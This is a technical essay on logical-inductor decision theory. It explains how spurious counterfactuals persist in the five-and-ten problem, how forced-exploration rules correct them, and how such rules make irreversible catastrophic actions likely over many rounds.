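# Forced exploration and catastrophic actions in logical-inductor decision theory

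## Why can an agent stay wrong about actions it never takes?

In decision theory, an agent estimates what would happen if it took each available action, then takes the one with the best estimate. These estimates are called action counterfactuals, and they include estimates for actions the agent won't take. An agent that learns from experience corrects its estimates by acting and observing the results. If it falsely believes that a good action is bad, it can avoid that action forever, because it never observes the result that would correct the belief.

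The usual fix is forced exploration, meaning any rule that makes an agent take an action for a reason other than expecting it to be best. This is dangerous if one of the actions does irreversible harm. The conflict is especially clear in agents that take their beliefs from a logical inductor, because we can write down both the false belief and the exact reason it persists. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) introduced this kind of algorithm.

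### Beliefs as market prices

Logical inductors handle uncertainty about logical facts. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a computer program that works out whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even. Someone who knows the program but has not run it has all the information needed to find the answer, but has not done the computation. Standard probability theory cannot represent this uncertainty, because it requires a reasoner to be at least as sure of any consequence of 1+1=2 as of 1+1=2 itself. An agent that runs a fixed program can have the same kind of uncertainty about its next action, which is the output of a computation it has not finished.

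The algorithm represents its beliefs as market prices. A share in a sentence pays one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. On each day n, the inductor posts a price for every sentence and must buy and sell shares at that price. A price of 75 cents means a probability of 75%. A separate process publishes a finite, growing list of proved facts. In the standard example, the list for day n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the natural numbers) with a proof of at most n characters.

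Traders are programs that bet against these prices. On day n, a trader reads the price history and places its orders, all in time polynomial in n. A trader exploits the market if the possible values of its holdings, given the facts proved so far, never fall below some fixed floor but rise without limit.

Suppose the market prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents every day and a trader buys one share a day. Until the proof appears on day t, the trader could lose everything it has paid, at most 50t cents. After that, it gains 50 cents a day forever. The logical induction criterion requires that no efficient trader can make unlimited gains like this while risking only a limited loss, and Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable pricing algorithm meets it.

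The criterion implies that a logical inductor will price "the nth digit of π is a 7" at about 10 cents for large n, provided no quick method predicts the digits. It also implies that if a program can quickly list refutable sentences, the price of the nth sentence on day n goes to zero, even if the refutation arrives much later. But the criterion limits only how much money the market loses. A logical inductor is still a logical inductor if every price on day 23 is changed to zero, because the market loses only a finite sum over a finite number of bad days. If no trader ever collects on an error, the market loses nothing from it, however long the error lasts.

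### Bets that lapse

A conditional contract is a bet that lapses, with no gain or loss, if its condition turns out false. A trader can assemble one from ordinary shares. To bet on φ given ψ at price p, it buys one share of "φ and ψ" and sells p shares of ψ. If ψ is false, all these shares are worthless and nobody owes anything. If ψ and φ are both true, the trader collects a dollar and pays out p. If ψ is true and φ false, it just pays out p. The purchase and the sale balance, so that the contract costs nothing to enter, exactly when

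$$p = \frac{\mathbb{P}_n(\varphi \wedge \psi)}{\mathbb{P}_n(\psi)}.$$

This is the standard formula for conditional probability. *Axioms for Rational Reinforcement Learning* (2011) derives it in much the same way, from contracts that pay nothing unless the condition holds.

With conditional prices in hand, an agent can score its options. Write A for the agent's action and U for the utility it receives. The expected utility of action a, conditional on taking it, is

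$$\mathbb{E}_n(U \mid A=a) = \sum_u u \cdot \mathbb{P}_n(U=u \mid A=a),$$

and the agent takes whichever action scores highest.

Demski and Garrabrant (2019) explain in *Embedded Agency* that an agent cannot use conditional probabilities to evaluate an action it is certain it will not take. If the agent gives "A = a" probability 0, it must also give probability 0 to "A = a and U = u" for every u, so the probability of U = u given A = a is 0/0, which is undefined. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) describes the same problem for policies. An algorithm that scores each policy by conditioning on its own output cannot score the policies it does not output.

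When A = a has probability 0, logical inductors by convention set every probability conditional on it to 1. This makes the theorems tidier but doesn't help the agent choose, since "U = 0 given A = a" and "U = 1 given A = a" both get probability 1.

The estimate is still unreliable if the agent gives the action a very small probability instead of zero. *Musings on Exploration* describes how dividing by such a small number magnifies any error in the joint probability. If the agent gives an action one chance in a million, an error of half a millionth in the joint probability moves the conditional probability by a half. If a logical-inductor agent never takes action a, the probability it assigns to taking a also shrinks over time, because "the agent takes a on day n" is refutable for every n, and the price of that sentence on day n goes to zero as n grows.

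### Five and ten

Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, showed how a false estimate can live in that gap permanently. Each round, an agent chooses between 5 and 10, and its utility is the chosen number divided by ten. Taking 5 yields 0.5 and taking 10 yields 1. The agent's program is

$$A_n = \begin{cases} 5 & \text{if } \mathbb{E}_n(U_n \mid A_n=5) > \mathbb{E}_n(U_n \mid A_n=10) \\ 10 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

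We cannot prove that this agent settles on 10, because there is a logical inductor that makes it settle on 5.

We can build that inductor by starting the market with a single trader that holds most of the money. Each day this trader spends all its money on conditional contracts that keep the price of "utility given 5" at about 0.5 and the price of "utility given 10" at about 0. The agent therefore takes 5 and receives 0.5. The price of "utility given 5" was right, so the trader breaks even on those contracts. The contracts on 10 are refunded because the agent did not take 10. The trader then has its money back and makes the same trades the next day.

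Other traders cannot correct the price because they lack the wealth to move it far and cannot gain wealth by being right. A rival trader that buys "utility given 10" at nearly nothing would make close to a dollar per contract if the agent ever took 10, but the agent never does, so the rival's contracts lapse too. Traders earn nothing from their opinions about 10 whether or not they are right, and the logical induction criterion is satisfied throughout.

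The construction requires each round's values of A and U to be known before the next round begins, so that the trader's money is available in time. Garrabrant notes that when the values arrive more slowly, the same construction works on a sparser subsequence of rounds.

This result shows that some logical inductor misleads the agent, but others may not. Garrabrant made the same point about a different game in a short talk three years later, *What would I do?* (2020). In this game, going left always wins and going right wins half the time. Whether the agent learns to go left depends on which logical inductor it uses. If the inductor puts the chance of winning near zero for left and at one half for right, the agent never goes left and so never produces the evidence that would correct the estimate.

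In the comments on Garrabrant's post, William_S asked whether the rich trader, a hand-picked bad case, represented the real difficulty. Sam Eisenstat replied that the dynamics of logical inductors are hard to analyse precisely, so people use something like worst-case analysis instead. He expected problems found this way to correspond to real problems in very capable agents, but called this a difficult question.

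Eisenstat also conceded that the toy problem can be fixed. If the inductor respects propositional logic and gives probability 1 to whatever the proof process has already proved, the agent can work out what 10 yields and will take it. But the example stands in for harder problems, in which the agent lacks the computing power to prove what an action leads to and must generalise from past cases. Nobody in the thread offered a similar fix for those.

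Demski and Garrabrant call the general pattern a spurious counterfactual. The agent estimates that an action is bad, so it avoids the action and never gets the feedback that would have corrected the estimate. Agents that decide by searching for proofs have their own version of this problem.

People asked to choose between a five-dollar and a ten-dollar bill do not get stuck like this, even when they know which one they will take. Demski and Garrabrant observe that a person might make an absurd prediction about taking the five, such as "I'd have to be blind", but this is harmless because the person takes the ten anyway. The formal agent can take the five while making an equally absurd prediction about the ten.

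### Expecting an action without taking it

William_S suggested adding new traders whenever the agent faces a decision, with enough money to bet on every action, so that the market gives each one a probability of at least some small ε. The agent would then start each decision believing it might take any action, without being forced to take unusual ones. William_S hoped the bad trader would then lose its wealth.

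The proposal removes the division by zero, but Eisenstat objected that the bad trader still loses no money. Its contracts are conditional on the agent taking 10, so they lapse whenever the agent doesn't, whatever probability the market gave to 10 beforehand. The trader can lose money only if the agent sometimes takes 10.

A second problem is that the subsidy can violate the logical induction criterion. If the agent never takes 10 and the subsidised price of "the agent takes 10" stays at ε, a trader can sell those shares every day, wait for the refutation and keep ε per share. Its profits are unbounded, so the market is no longer a logical inductor. A price can therefore stay above zero forever only if the event sometimes happens.

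Economists have met the same obstacle with human forecasters in decision markets, which are prediction markets whose organiser uses the forecasts to choose among actions. Wang and Pfeiffer (2023), in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, explain that no strictly proper scoring rule (a payment scheme under which honest forecasts earn the most on average) can be used to score a forecast about an action the organiser did not select. In the standard solution, the organiser chooses at random, giving every action some chance of selection, and so sometimes carries out an action that was forecast to be worse than another.

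Without that randomness, the incentives can be worse than in Garrabrant's example, where the bad trader only breaks even. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) cites Othman and Sandholm's result that, in certain decision markets, a fully informed trader with no stake in the outcome can profit by causing the organiser to pick a worse option.

Wang and Pfeiffer's own mechanisms avoid the random choice by grading forecasts against a proxy, such as a private signal that the organiser holds about an action, so forecasters get paid whether or not the organiser takes the action. But the proxy must correlate with how good the action is. Their simulations set the signal to be right two times in three. The agent in the five-and-ten problem has no comparable proxy for how good taking the 10 is.

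The later paper *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld and Demski, 2023) starts from the need for trials. It requires, roughly, that an agent test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow the ones that lead to the high rewards they predict. Such tests, if run properly, would refute the rich trader's claim about 10.

No physical agent can be quite sure that its hardware will run its program correctly, so no action ever has probability exactly zero. Demski and Garrabrant give two reasons why this doubt often can't replace forced exploration. One is that if an agent is 95% sure that it faces a five-and-ten problem, the usual failure can occur within that 95%.

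Their other reason concerns what the agent assumes when it considers an unlikely action. Suppose an agent almost always goes left, and would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. To estimate the value of going right, it conditions on having gone right, and therefore on being damaged. If going left is worth 0.5, and going right is worth 1 to a healthy agent but 0 to a damaged one, then the conditional expected utility of going right is well-defined and equals 0. The agent therefore goes left, even when it is healthy and going right would be worth more.

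### False hazards and real ones

The same problem can arise without markets or uncertainty about logic. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, found it in AIXI, an idealised agent that spreads its belief over all computable environments and maximises expected discounted reward. AIXI learns to predict the value of the actions it takes, but generally not the value of the actions it doesn't take.

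Leike and Hutter's most striking case is the dogmatic prior. Let π be any computable policy, even a bad one, and let ξ be an ordinary mixture of all the environments AIXI considers. Let ν be an environment that behaves exactly like ξ while the agent follows π, but gives reward 0 forever once the agent deviates. They call that outcome hell. The agent's prior puts weight ½ on ν and ε/2 on ξ.

As long as the agent follows π, the two components assign every observation the same probability, so Bayes' rule never shifts their relative weights, and the agent's belief in ν stays at 1/(1+ε). Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, departing from π can be worth at most ε/(1+ε), which is less than ε. The agent therefore keeps following π as long as its expected value from doing so exceeds ε. With ε at 0.01, it assigns hell a probability of about 99% on the first day and on every later day while it follows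 π. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still treats the dogmatic prior as a problem for AIXI, one that added exploration can ease.

Leike and Hutter's hell is an example of a trap, a state with permanently lower value from which no later action can escape. A catastrophic action leads into a trap, possibly the first time the agent takes it. The agent with the dogmatic prior believes that every departure from π is catastrophic. Whether this belief is true depends on the environment, and the theorem does not settle it. The belief is true in ν and false in a harmless environment that matches ν along π, but the agent takes the same actions, receives the same rewards and holds the same beliefs at every step in both.

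The same substitution works in the five-and-ten problem if the first choice of 10 reduces utility to 0 in that round and every later one, with everything else unchanged. The rich trader's price for "utility given 10" is now accurate. The agent takes 5 and receives 0.5, the contracts on 10 lapse, and the trader gets its money back, so the accounts are exactly the same as in the original problem.

In the discussion after Garrabrant's talk, David Manheim brought up a robot from Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real*. The robot refuses to cross a street even when no cars are coming, because it has never crossed and so does not know whether a car would hit it. This caution is absurd on an empty street, but it might save the robot on a street where cars come round a blind corner. In both cases, the robot has no past crossings to learn from.

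An agent could tell the two versions of the problem apart if it could prove what taking 10 does, as in Eisenstat's fix for the toy case, but it can't do so from its own record alone. A rule that makes the agent take 10 occasionally would give it the missing evidence in Garrabrant's version, but in the altered version the agent would lose all its utility from the first time it took 10 onward.

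## How do forced-exploration rules work?

A forced-exploration rule controls only when the agent acts on its estimates, which still come from the market. The most common kind is epsilon-exploration, in which the agent takes every action with at least a small fixed frequency ε. Many learning programs do this by drawing random numbers. A logical-inductor agent is normally deterministic, so it uses the market's prices to decide when to explore.

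### The threshold rule

Garrabrant's threshold rule puts two new lines at the top of the five-and-ten agent's program:

$$A_n = \begin{cases} 5 & \text{if } \mathbb{P}_n(A_n=5) < \varepsilon \\ 10 & \text{if } \mathbb{P}_n(A_n=10) < \varepsilon \\ 5 & \text{if } \mathbb{E}_n(U_n \mid A_n=5) > \mathbb{E}_n(U_n \mid A_n=10) \\ 10 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The agent reads the lines from the top and follows the first one that applies. The new lines are a probabilistic chicken rule, which makes the agent take any action whose market probability is below ε. The name comes from the "chicken rule" used by some proof-searching agents, which take any action they can prove they will not take.

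Let ε be 0.01, and suppose the market's estimates favour 5. The agent then takes 10 only on rounds when a share in "the agent takes 10" costs less than one cent. If the share cost half a cent, the agent would take 10 and every buyer would collect a dollar, so traders would buy and push the price up. If it cost two cents, the agent would take 5 and every seller would keep the two cents, so traders would sell and push the price down. The price therefore settles very close to one cent, which is fair only if the agent takes 10 on about one round in a hundred.

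Demski and Garrabrant state the rule more briefly, saying that an agent that is too sure of its action takes a different one. The two versions are equivalent when there are only two actions, since being more than 99% sure of taking 5 means giving 10 a probability below 1%, but they can differ when there are three. An agent that switches unpredictably between two favourites is never very sure of either, so the brief version might never make it try the third action, while a separate threshold for each action would.

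### The enforcing trader's losses

Under the original program, the enforcing trader could hold the price of "utility given 10" near zero at no cost, because its contracts on 10 always lapsed. With ε at 0.01, the agent takes 10 about once in a hundred rounds. On those rounds the utility is 1, so the trader owes about a dollar on every contract it sold for almost nothing.

Suppose the trader starts with $1,000. If it backs its contracts with all its money, as in the original construction, the first forced 10 ruins it. If it risks only half its money each round, it has $500 left after the first forced 10, $250 after the second, and less than a dollar after the tenth, at around round 1,000.

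The trader could try to limit its losses by holding the price of "utility given 10" just below 0.5, which is enough to keep the agent on 5. But it would still lose 51 cents on each contract sold at 49 cents whenever the agent takes 10. Alternatively, it could try to prevent the trials by buying shares in "the agent takes 10" until their price stays above one cent. The agent would then keep taking 5, so the shares would be worthless and the trader would lose more than a cent per share every round. With either strategy, a trader with finite money would eventually run out.

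The traders on the other side of these bets win the money, which lets them move prices. Once "utility given 10" rises above 0.5, the agent prefers 10 and takes 5 only when the threshold forces it to. It then takes 10 on about 99% of rounds and 5 on about 1%, for an average utility of 0.995, compared with the 0.5 it would have kept getting without exploration.

### Why exploration has to be unpredictable

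Exploring on a fixed timetable, such as taking 10 on every hundredth round, would not stop the enforcing trader, because the trader can compute the timetable. It would trade only on the other 99 rounds, so it would never hold a contract on 10 when the agent took 10. The market would price 10 correctly on rounds 100, 200, 300 and so on, and wrongly on all the rest. The agent would try 10 infinitely often and still take 5 on 99% of rounds.

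Demski and Garrabrant describe this as a failure to generalise. An agent that can tell it isn't about to explore can treat the current round as a different kind of case, where the results of past exploration need not apply. Exploration may be the only source of data about some actions, so the agent must not be able to ignore that data.

Predictability also brings back the division by zero. *Predictable Exploration* finds that if the inductor can easily predict the source that drives exploration, the agent could predict its own action. Its conditional expectations for the other actions might then be inaccurate or undefined, which is the problem exploration was meant to solve.

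The threshold rule avoids both problems without using randomness. The rule depends only on the day's price for "the agent takes 10", so anyone who knew that price to enough decimal places could tell whether the agent explores on day n. But the traders' orders determine the price, so they have to bet before it is final.

Garrabrant and colleagues analysed sentences of this type. For a fixed probability p, they define a sentence for each day that is true if and only if the market prices it below p on that day. Each sentence resembles the liar paradox ("this sentence is false"), since a low price makes it true and a high price makes it false. They proved that the price tends to p.

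If the price is clearly below p on infinitely many days, a trader can make unlimited profits by buying one share on each of those days, because the sentence is true each time and every share pays a dollar but costs less than p. If the price is clearly above p infinitely often, a trader can make unlimited profits by selling. Neither can happen in a logical inductor.

The remaining possibility is a price extremely close to p. Traders' orders must vary continuously with the price, so no trader can switch abruptly from buying heavily just below p to selling heavily just above it. Each trader has a price at which it stops buying, and the market can set a price that balances all the orders. For large n, this price is so close to p that no efficient trader can tell which side of p it will fall on. If p is 0.8, the price looks to these traders 80% likely to land just below 0.8 and 20% likely to land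 just above.

Garrabrant and colleagues give a human comparison in which a friend with a very precise brain scanner asks how likely you think this claim is: "you will assign probability below 80% to this claim at 10 tomorrow morning". If you become confident that the claim is true, your probability rises above 80% and you should expect the claim to be false, while if you become confident that it is false, you should expect it to be true. By 10 o'clock your probability is so near 80% that you can't tell which side of 80% the scanner will show.

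Exploration of this kind is therefore unpredictable only to reasoners with limited computing power. Anyone who can compute the day's prices exactly can easily work out the day's outcome afterwards. Real coin flips would also work. Garrabrant and colleagues mention that one can build a logical inductor with a random bit added each day, but they omit the details from their paper.

The frequency of exploration need not converge to ε. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate why with blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on sentences, where every sentence in a block has the same truth value, determined by a digit of π that is very hard to compute. A reasoner who cannot compute the digits should give each sentence a probability of 50%. If a block of a billion sentences turns out true, most of the sentences forecast at 50% so far will have been true, and a later, larger block of false sentences can reverse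 that. They prove that, in general, the average error comes arbitrarily close to zero infinitely often. It converges to zero if an efficient program can work out each earlier outcome before the market prices the next sentence.

The share of rounds on which the threshold agent takes 5 therefore keeps returning to about ε or less, but could rise above that in between. The agent might explore many times in a row, as long as no efficient trader could have predicted the run.

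### A sentence that triggers exploration

Another rule separates the decision to explore from the choice of what to try. It uses a sentence S_n that is true exactly when the market gives it a probability below ε:

$$S_n \leftrightarrow \left(\mathbb{P}_n(S_n) < \varepsilon\right).$$

Gödel's diagonal lemma, the standard method for writing a sentence that refers to itself, guarantees that such a sentence exists. On round n the agent does the following:

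1. It runs the logical inductor for n steps to get the prices.
2. It looks up the price of S_n. If the price is ε or more, S_n is false, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimated utility.
3. If the price is below ε, S_n is true and the agent explores. It takes whichever action has the lowest probability conditional on S_n, meaning the action it least expects to take if it explores.

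The agent reads prices that the inductor has already produced, so the rule is not circular. The price of S_n tends to ε by the result about liar-like sentences, and the agent explores in about a fraction ε of rounds.

Step 3 spreads these rounds evenly over the actions. Suppose there are four actions, each with a contract that pays a dollar if the agent takes that action and lapses if the agent doesn't explore. The four prices add up to about a dollar, so the cheapest contract costs at most about 25 cents. When the agent explores, it takes the action with the cheapest contract, so a trader that always bought that contract would gain at least about 75 cents each time. These gains can be prevented only if the prices get so close together that no trader can identify the cheapest, so each price approaches 25 cents. In general, if A is the set of available actions and |A| is their number, each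 action has a limiting frequency of at least ε/|A|. As with the threshold rule, slow feedback can make the actual frequencies swing around their limiting values.

In the five-and-ten problem with ε = 0.01, an agent using the sentence rule explores on 1% of rounds. It takes 5 on half of those and 10, which it would have taken anyway, on the other half. It therefore takes 5 on 0.5% of all rounds, compared with 1% under the threshold rule, and its average utility is 0.9975. The difference grows with the number of actions. With ten actions and the same ε, the threshold rule makes the agent take inferior actions on about 9% of rounds, because each of the nine inferior actions has its own 1% minimum. Under the sentence rule, the agent is forced to take them on 0.9% of rounds.

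### LIEDT and LICDT

Step 2 can use either evidential or causal decision theory to estimate an action's utility. Evidential decision theory evaluates an action by how good the outcome is likely to be given the news that one has taken it, while causal decision theory evaluates it by what taking it would bring about. Each theory has a logical-inductor version that uses the sentence S_n to explore.

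LIEDT, the evidential version, scores actions as the original five-and-ten agent does: when it isn't exploring, it maximises $\mathbb{E}_n(U_n \mid A_n = a)$.

LICDT, the causal version, adds the condition that the agent takes the action as exploration, and maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_n(U_n \mid A_n = a \wedge S_n).$$

LICDT uses exploration rounds much as a medical researcher uses a randomised trial. If doctors give a drug mainly to the sickest patients, patients who take it may do badly even if it helps. Assigning the drug at random breaks the link between the treatment and the patient's condition. Exploration likewise doesn't depend on the agent's reasons for an action, so LICDT is meant to ignore any link between those reasons and the state of the world.

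The extra condition changes nothing for an action that the agent takes only when exploring, so the two estimates are the same. For the agent's usual action, the estimates differ if a deliberate choice regularly yields more or less than an exploratory one. For example, once an agent with ε = 0.01 has settled on 10, LIEDT estimates the value of 10 from the 99.5% of rounds on which the agent takes it, while LICDT uses only the 0.5% on which the agent takes it as exploration.

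In the simplest case, LIEDT and LICDT provably converge to the same behaviour, taking the best action on every round except when they explore. This case requires that utility depends only on the action taken, that this dependence is the same in every round and for every agent, and that no two actions give the same utility.

To see why, suppose the market's estimate for an action a stays too low by at least δ. A trader can buy one contract on a's utility each round. The contract gains at least δ if the agent takes a and lapses otherwise. Exploration makes the agent take a infinitely often, so the trader's profit grows without bound, which the logical induction criterion forbids. If the estimate is too high, a trader can sell instead. For LICDT, the trader uses contracts that also lapse if the agent isn't exploring. All the estimates therefore approach the true utilities.

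The agent's utility estimates only need to be accurate enough to rank the actions correctly. In the five-and-ten problem, the utilities are 0.5 and 1, so the ranking is correct once each estimate is off by less than 0.25. The theorem excludes ties because, if two actions had equal utility, tiny errors could keep switching the agent between them however accurate its estimates became.

Exploration also limits the problem that *Musings on Exploration* describes with dividing by small probabilities. When every action has a probability of at least ε/|A|, the division magnifies an error in the joint probability by at most |A|/ε, which is 200 in the running example. An error of a tenth of a percentage point in the joint probability can still move the conditional probability by 20 points, so the agent takes longer to reach reliable estimates when ε is small.

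### Exploring less and less often

With a fixed ε, the agent keeps losing utility to exploration long after it has learned which action is best. The post *density zero exploration*, which credits the idea to Garrabrant, gives a schedule under which the agent explores infinitely often but on a fraction of rounds that tends to zero. The probability of exploring then depends on the round n, so we can write it as ε_n.

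The schedule must meet two conditions. If actions have only short-term effects, ε_n must tend to zero so that the agent's behaviour approaches the best possible. The sum of all the ε_n must also be infinite, so that a trader that misprices a good action keeps losing money until it has none left.

Setting ε_n to 1/2ⁿ fails the second condition. These probabilities add up to 1, so the expected number of explorations over all rounds is only one, and a rich enough trader can absorb the loss. Setting ε_n to 1/n looks better because the expected number grows without limit, reaching about 7.5 after a thousand rounds and 14.4 after a million.

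But a trader can bet on only some rounds. Suppose the most important decisions come on rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and the trader misprices good actions only on those rounds. The agent explores with probability 1/2ᵏ on the kth of these rounds, so it again expects to explore only once over all of them.

If the agent explores based on a price threshold instead of at random, the trader can prevent exploration on its chosen rounds by buying shares in the untried action until their price is just above the threshold. The shares then become worthless, but they cost only about 1/2ᵏ dollars each. Holding one share on each of these rounds would cost the trader about a dollar in total, however long the game lasted. With a fixed threshold ε, each share would cost at least ε dollars.

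The agent therefore needs an infinite total amount of exploration on every infinite set of rounds that a trader could pick out. Traders are efficient programs, so only efficiently computable sets matter. The post gives each such set X a positive weight p(X), with all the weights adding up to 1. This is possible because one can list the programs that provably run in polynomial time and assign weights to them. The agent then explores on round n with probability

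$$\varepsilon_n = \sum_X p(X)\, X_n, \qquad X_n = \begin{cases} 1/k & \text{if } n \text{ is the } k\text{th member of } X \\ 0 & \text{if } n \text{ is not in } X. \end{cases}$$

On the kth round of any set X, the agent explores with probability at least p(X)/k. If X is infinite, these probabilities add up to at least p(X) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which is infinite. The overall exploration probability ε_n still tends to zero. A finite number of sets hold 99% of the weight, and their contributions eventually become negligible. The remaining sets contribute at most 1%. The same argument works with 99.9% or any higher figure below 100%, so ε_n eventually falls below any given positive number.

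These guarantees can take an extremely long time to have any effect. Suppose the set of powers of two has a weight of 0.001. Its own term in the sum produces one expected exploration only when 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … reaches 1,000, which takes about 10⁴³⁴ powers of two. Other sets in the sum add some exploration on those rounds, but the theorem doesn't guarantee any particular amount.

*a difficulty with density zero exploration* points out that slow feedback can also break the natural proof that the agent explores infinitely often. The proof is by contradiction. If exploration ever stopped, a trader could sell a share in "the agent explores" every round and collect 1/k dollars in round k, for an unlimited total. But the trader may have to wait a long time to learn whether each exploration happened. If it sells without waiting, its possible debt has no upper limit, so its risk is not limited in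 the sense the logical induction criterion requires. If it waits, it may make too few sales. For example, if the result of round k arrives only at round 2k, a trader that holds one open bet at a time can sell on rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. It receives 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, which never exceeds two dollars.

With a fixed ε, the trader loses nothing by waiting, because each sale brings in at least about ε however late it comes. According to an update to the same post, the decaying schedule also works if the delays have a bound that a program can compute quickly enough. Some efficiently computable set of rounds is then spaced so widely that each result arrives before the next round in the set. The schedule includes a separate series p(X)/k for that set, where k counts the set's members, so the trader can wait for every result and still make unlimited profits if exploration stops. The agent must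 therefore explore infinitely often on those rounds.

The decaying schedule makes exploration rarer but never ends it. *Density zero exploration* acknowledges that this is unsafe if one of the actions destroys all value forever, since the agent must never take that action.

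## How likely is a catastrophe when exploration is forced?

An agent that explores sometimes takes actions it expects to be bad. In the discussion printed with *What would I do?*, Ben Pace worried that exploration was an edge case the agent would only pretend it might act on. Garrabrant answered that the agent does take those actions, with probability ε. If one of them is catastrophic, we can calculate how long the agent is likely to go before taking it.

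Take the altered five-and-ten problem, in which the first choice of 10 reduces utility to 0 in that round and every later one. The agent normally takes 5. It follows the sentence rule with ε = 0.001, so it explores on one round in a thousand and takes 10 on half of those rounds. The chance of a forced 10 is therefore 0.0005 per decision. If we treat the rounds as independent, the chance of getting through N decisions without one is

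$$(1-0.0005)^N \approx e^{-0.0005N}.$$

The chance of at least one forced 10 is about 39% after 1,000 decisions, passes 50% at decision 1,386, and reaches 99.3% after 10,000. *Musings on Exploration* lists flying downward near the ground among the actions nobody should explore, along with launching a nuclear arsenal and overwriting one's own source code with random bits. At the same rate of exploration, an autopilot making ten decisions a second would reach a 50% chance of a forced dive in less than two and a half minutes.

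The threshold rule is riskier at the same ε because it gives each action its own minimum probability of ε. The chance of a forced 10 doubles to 0.001 per decision, so the chance of at least one in 1,000 decisions is about 63%. Under the sentence rule, the risk depends on the share of actions that are catastrophic. If one action in ten is catastrophic, the agent takes it on average once every 10,000 decisions, and the chance that it does so at least once in that many decisions is about 63%.

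These figures include only forced choices. The agent might also take 10 deliberately, because a market can overprice an untried action as easily as underprice it.

### How far the independence assumption can be trusted

A logical-inductor agent is deterministic, so the round on which it first takes 10 is fixed by its program. The percentages are for an observer who can't compute the market's prices, and they hold only if forced choices don't cluster. According to a reply in the comments on *What would I do?*, forced choices might cluster because they are unpredictable but "not locally independent".

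Clustering postpones the first catastrophe. If forced 10s came in runs of ten at the same overall frequency, a new run would start on only one round in 20,000, and the risk would be about 5% after 1,000 decisions and 39% after 10,000. Dependence between rounds can also raise the risk, but only slightly at first, because the chance of at least one forced 10 can't exceed the expected number of them, which is 0.5 after 1,000 decisions.

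The early rounds are harder to predict because a logical inductor can post any prices on a finite number of days. If we set every price to zero for the first 10,000 days, the exploration sentence is priced below ε and the agent explores on every round in that period. If we set the price of that sentence to one dollar instead, the agent doesn't explore during those days. The calculation above applies once the market has learned to price the sentence near ε. With a fixed ε, though, every logical inductor eventually makes the agent take each action.

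### Exploring less often over time

Let p_t be the chance that the agent has to take 10 on round t. The chance that it never has to in the first N rounds is the product of the factors (1 − p_t). We start from round 2 because a schedule of p_t = 1/t would force the agent to take 10 on round 1.

For p_t = 1/t, the product is

$$\frac12\cdot\frac23\cdot\frac34\cdots\frac{N-1}{N}=\frac1N.$$

Each numerator cancels the previous denominator, so the agent has a one in 1,000 chance of lasting 1,000 rounds, and its chance of lasting forever is zero.

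For p_t = 1/t², each factor equals (t − 1)(t + 1)/t², and a similar cancellation leaves

$$\prod_{t=2}^{N}\left(1-\frac1{t^2}\right)=\frac{N+1}{2N},$$

which tends to one half. Most of the danger comes early. The chance of a forced 10 is already 25% on round 2 and reaches 45% by the end of round 10.

| Chance of a forced 10 on round t | Risk within 1,000 rounds | Risk within 10,000 rounds | Risk in the limit |
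|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 39% | 99.3% | 100% |
| 1/t | 99.9% | 99.99% | 100% |
| 1/t² | 49.95% | 49.995% | 50% |
| 0.001/t | 0.65% | 0.87% | 100% |

If the chances p_t of catastrophe have an infinite sum, the agent's probability of surviving forever is zero. This is because 1 − p is never greater than e^(−p), so the probability of surviving is at most e^(−Σp_t). If the sum is finite and no p_t equals 1, the agent has some chance of surviving forever.

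In *density zero exploration*, the total amount of exploration has to be infinite so that a trader who misprices a good action eventually runs out of money. This infinite total also makes a catastrophe certain.

The agent can't rely on dangerous rounds being rare either. Suppose 10 is catastrophic only on rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. Under the simple 1/t schedule, the chances of catastrophe on those rounds add up to 1, and the agent survives forever with probability 29%. But under the full schedule in *density zero exploration*, the exploration chances add up to infinity on every infinite set of rounds that an efficient program can pick out, including this one, so the agent's chance of surviving forever is zero.

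A catastrophe that is certain in the limit may still take extremely long to become likely. With p_t = 0.001/t, the risk is 1.3% after a million rounds and doesn't reach one half until about round 10³⁰¹. If 10 is in fact harmless and better than 5, the agent needs just as long to have an even chance of trying it once.

Slow feedback can also prevent us from proving that an agent with a decaying exploration schedule explores infinitely often, although *a difficulty with density zero exploration* presents this as strongly expected. Without that proof, we can't be sure that the catastrophe happens or that the agent corrects its false beliefs.

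### Survivors have no data

If the first trial of an action is fatal, an agent is still alive after N rounds exactly when it has not tried the action in those rounds:

$$P(\text{alive after } N \text{ rounds}) = P(\text{never tried in } N \text{ rounds}).$$

No exploration schedule can make the agent likely to try 10 and also likely to survive. Under the schedule 1/t², the agent survives half the time, but in those cases it never takes 10 and learns nothing about it. Delaying the start of the schedule until round 100 raises the chance of survival to 99% but lowers the chance of ever trying 10 to 1%.

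The agent can't tell the altered problem from the original one, so the same numbers apply when 10 is the better choice. Under the 1/t² schedule, exploration makes the agent take a harmless 10 an average of about 0.64 times over infinitely many rounds. A rich trader who keeps the price of "utility given 10" too low could easily afford the resulting losses.

A commenter on Garrabrant's talk defended forced exploration by arguing that we have to accept some failures in order to learn, unless we can assume that the world follows simple rules. For example, the universe might reward a person for diving into a sewer, and someone who refuses to dive would never find out. The argument is reasonable in this case because the diver can climb out and act on what they learned, but an agent that dies on its first trial can't use the knowledge.

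The records of survivors are also misleading when an action is only sometimes fatal. Suppose each trial has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. About 39% of agents survive their first nine trials, and none of them has a catastrophe on record. A survivor that estimated the danger from the frequency of catastrophes in its own record would put it at zero.

### What a smaller ε costs

A small enough ε keeps the risk low over the agent's expected lifetime. For a risk of about 1% over 10,000 decisions, the chance of a forced 10 has to be about one in a million per decision, so ε has to be about 0.000002. But in the original five-and-ten problem, an agent with this ε that starts out believing 10 is bad has a 99% chance of taking 5 on all 10,000 rounds and getting half the utility it could have had.

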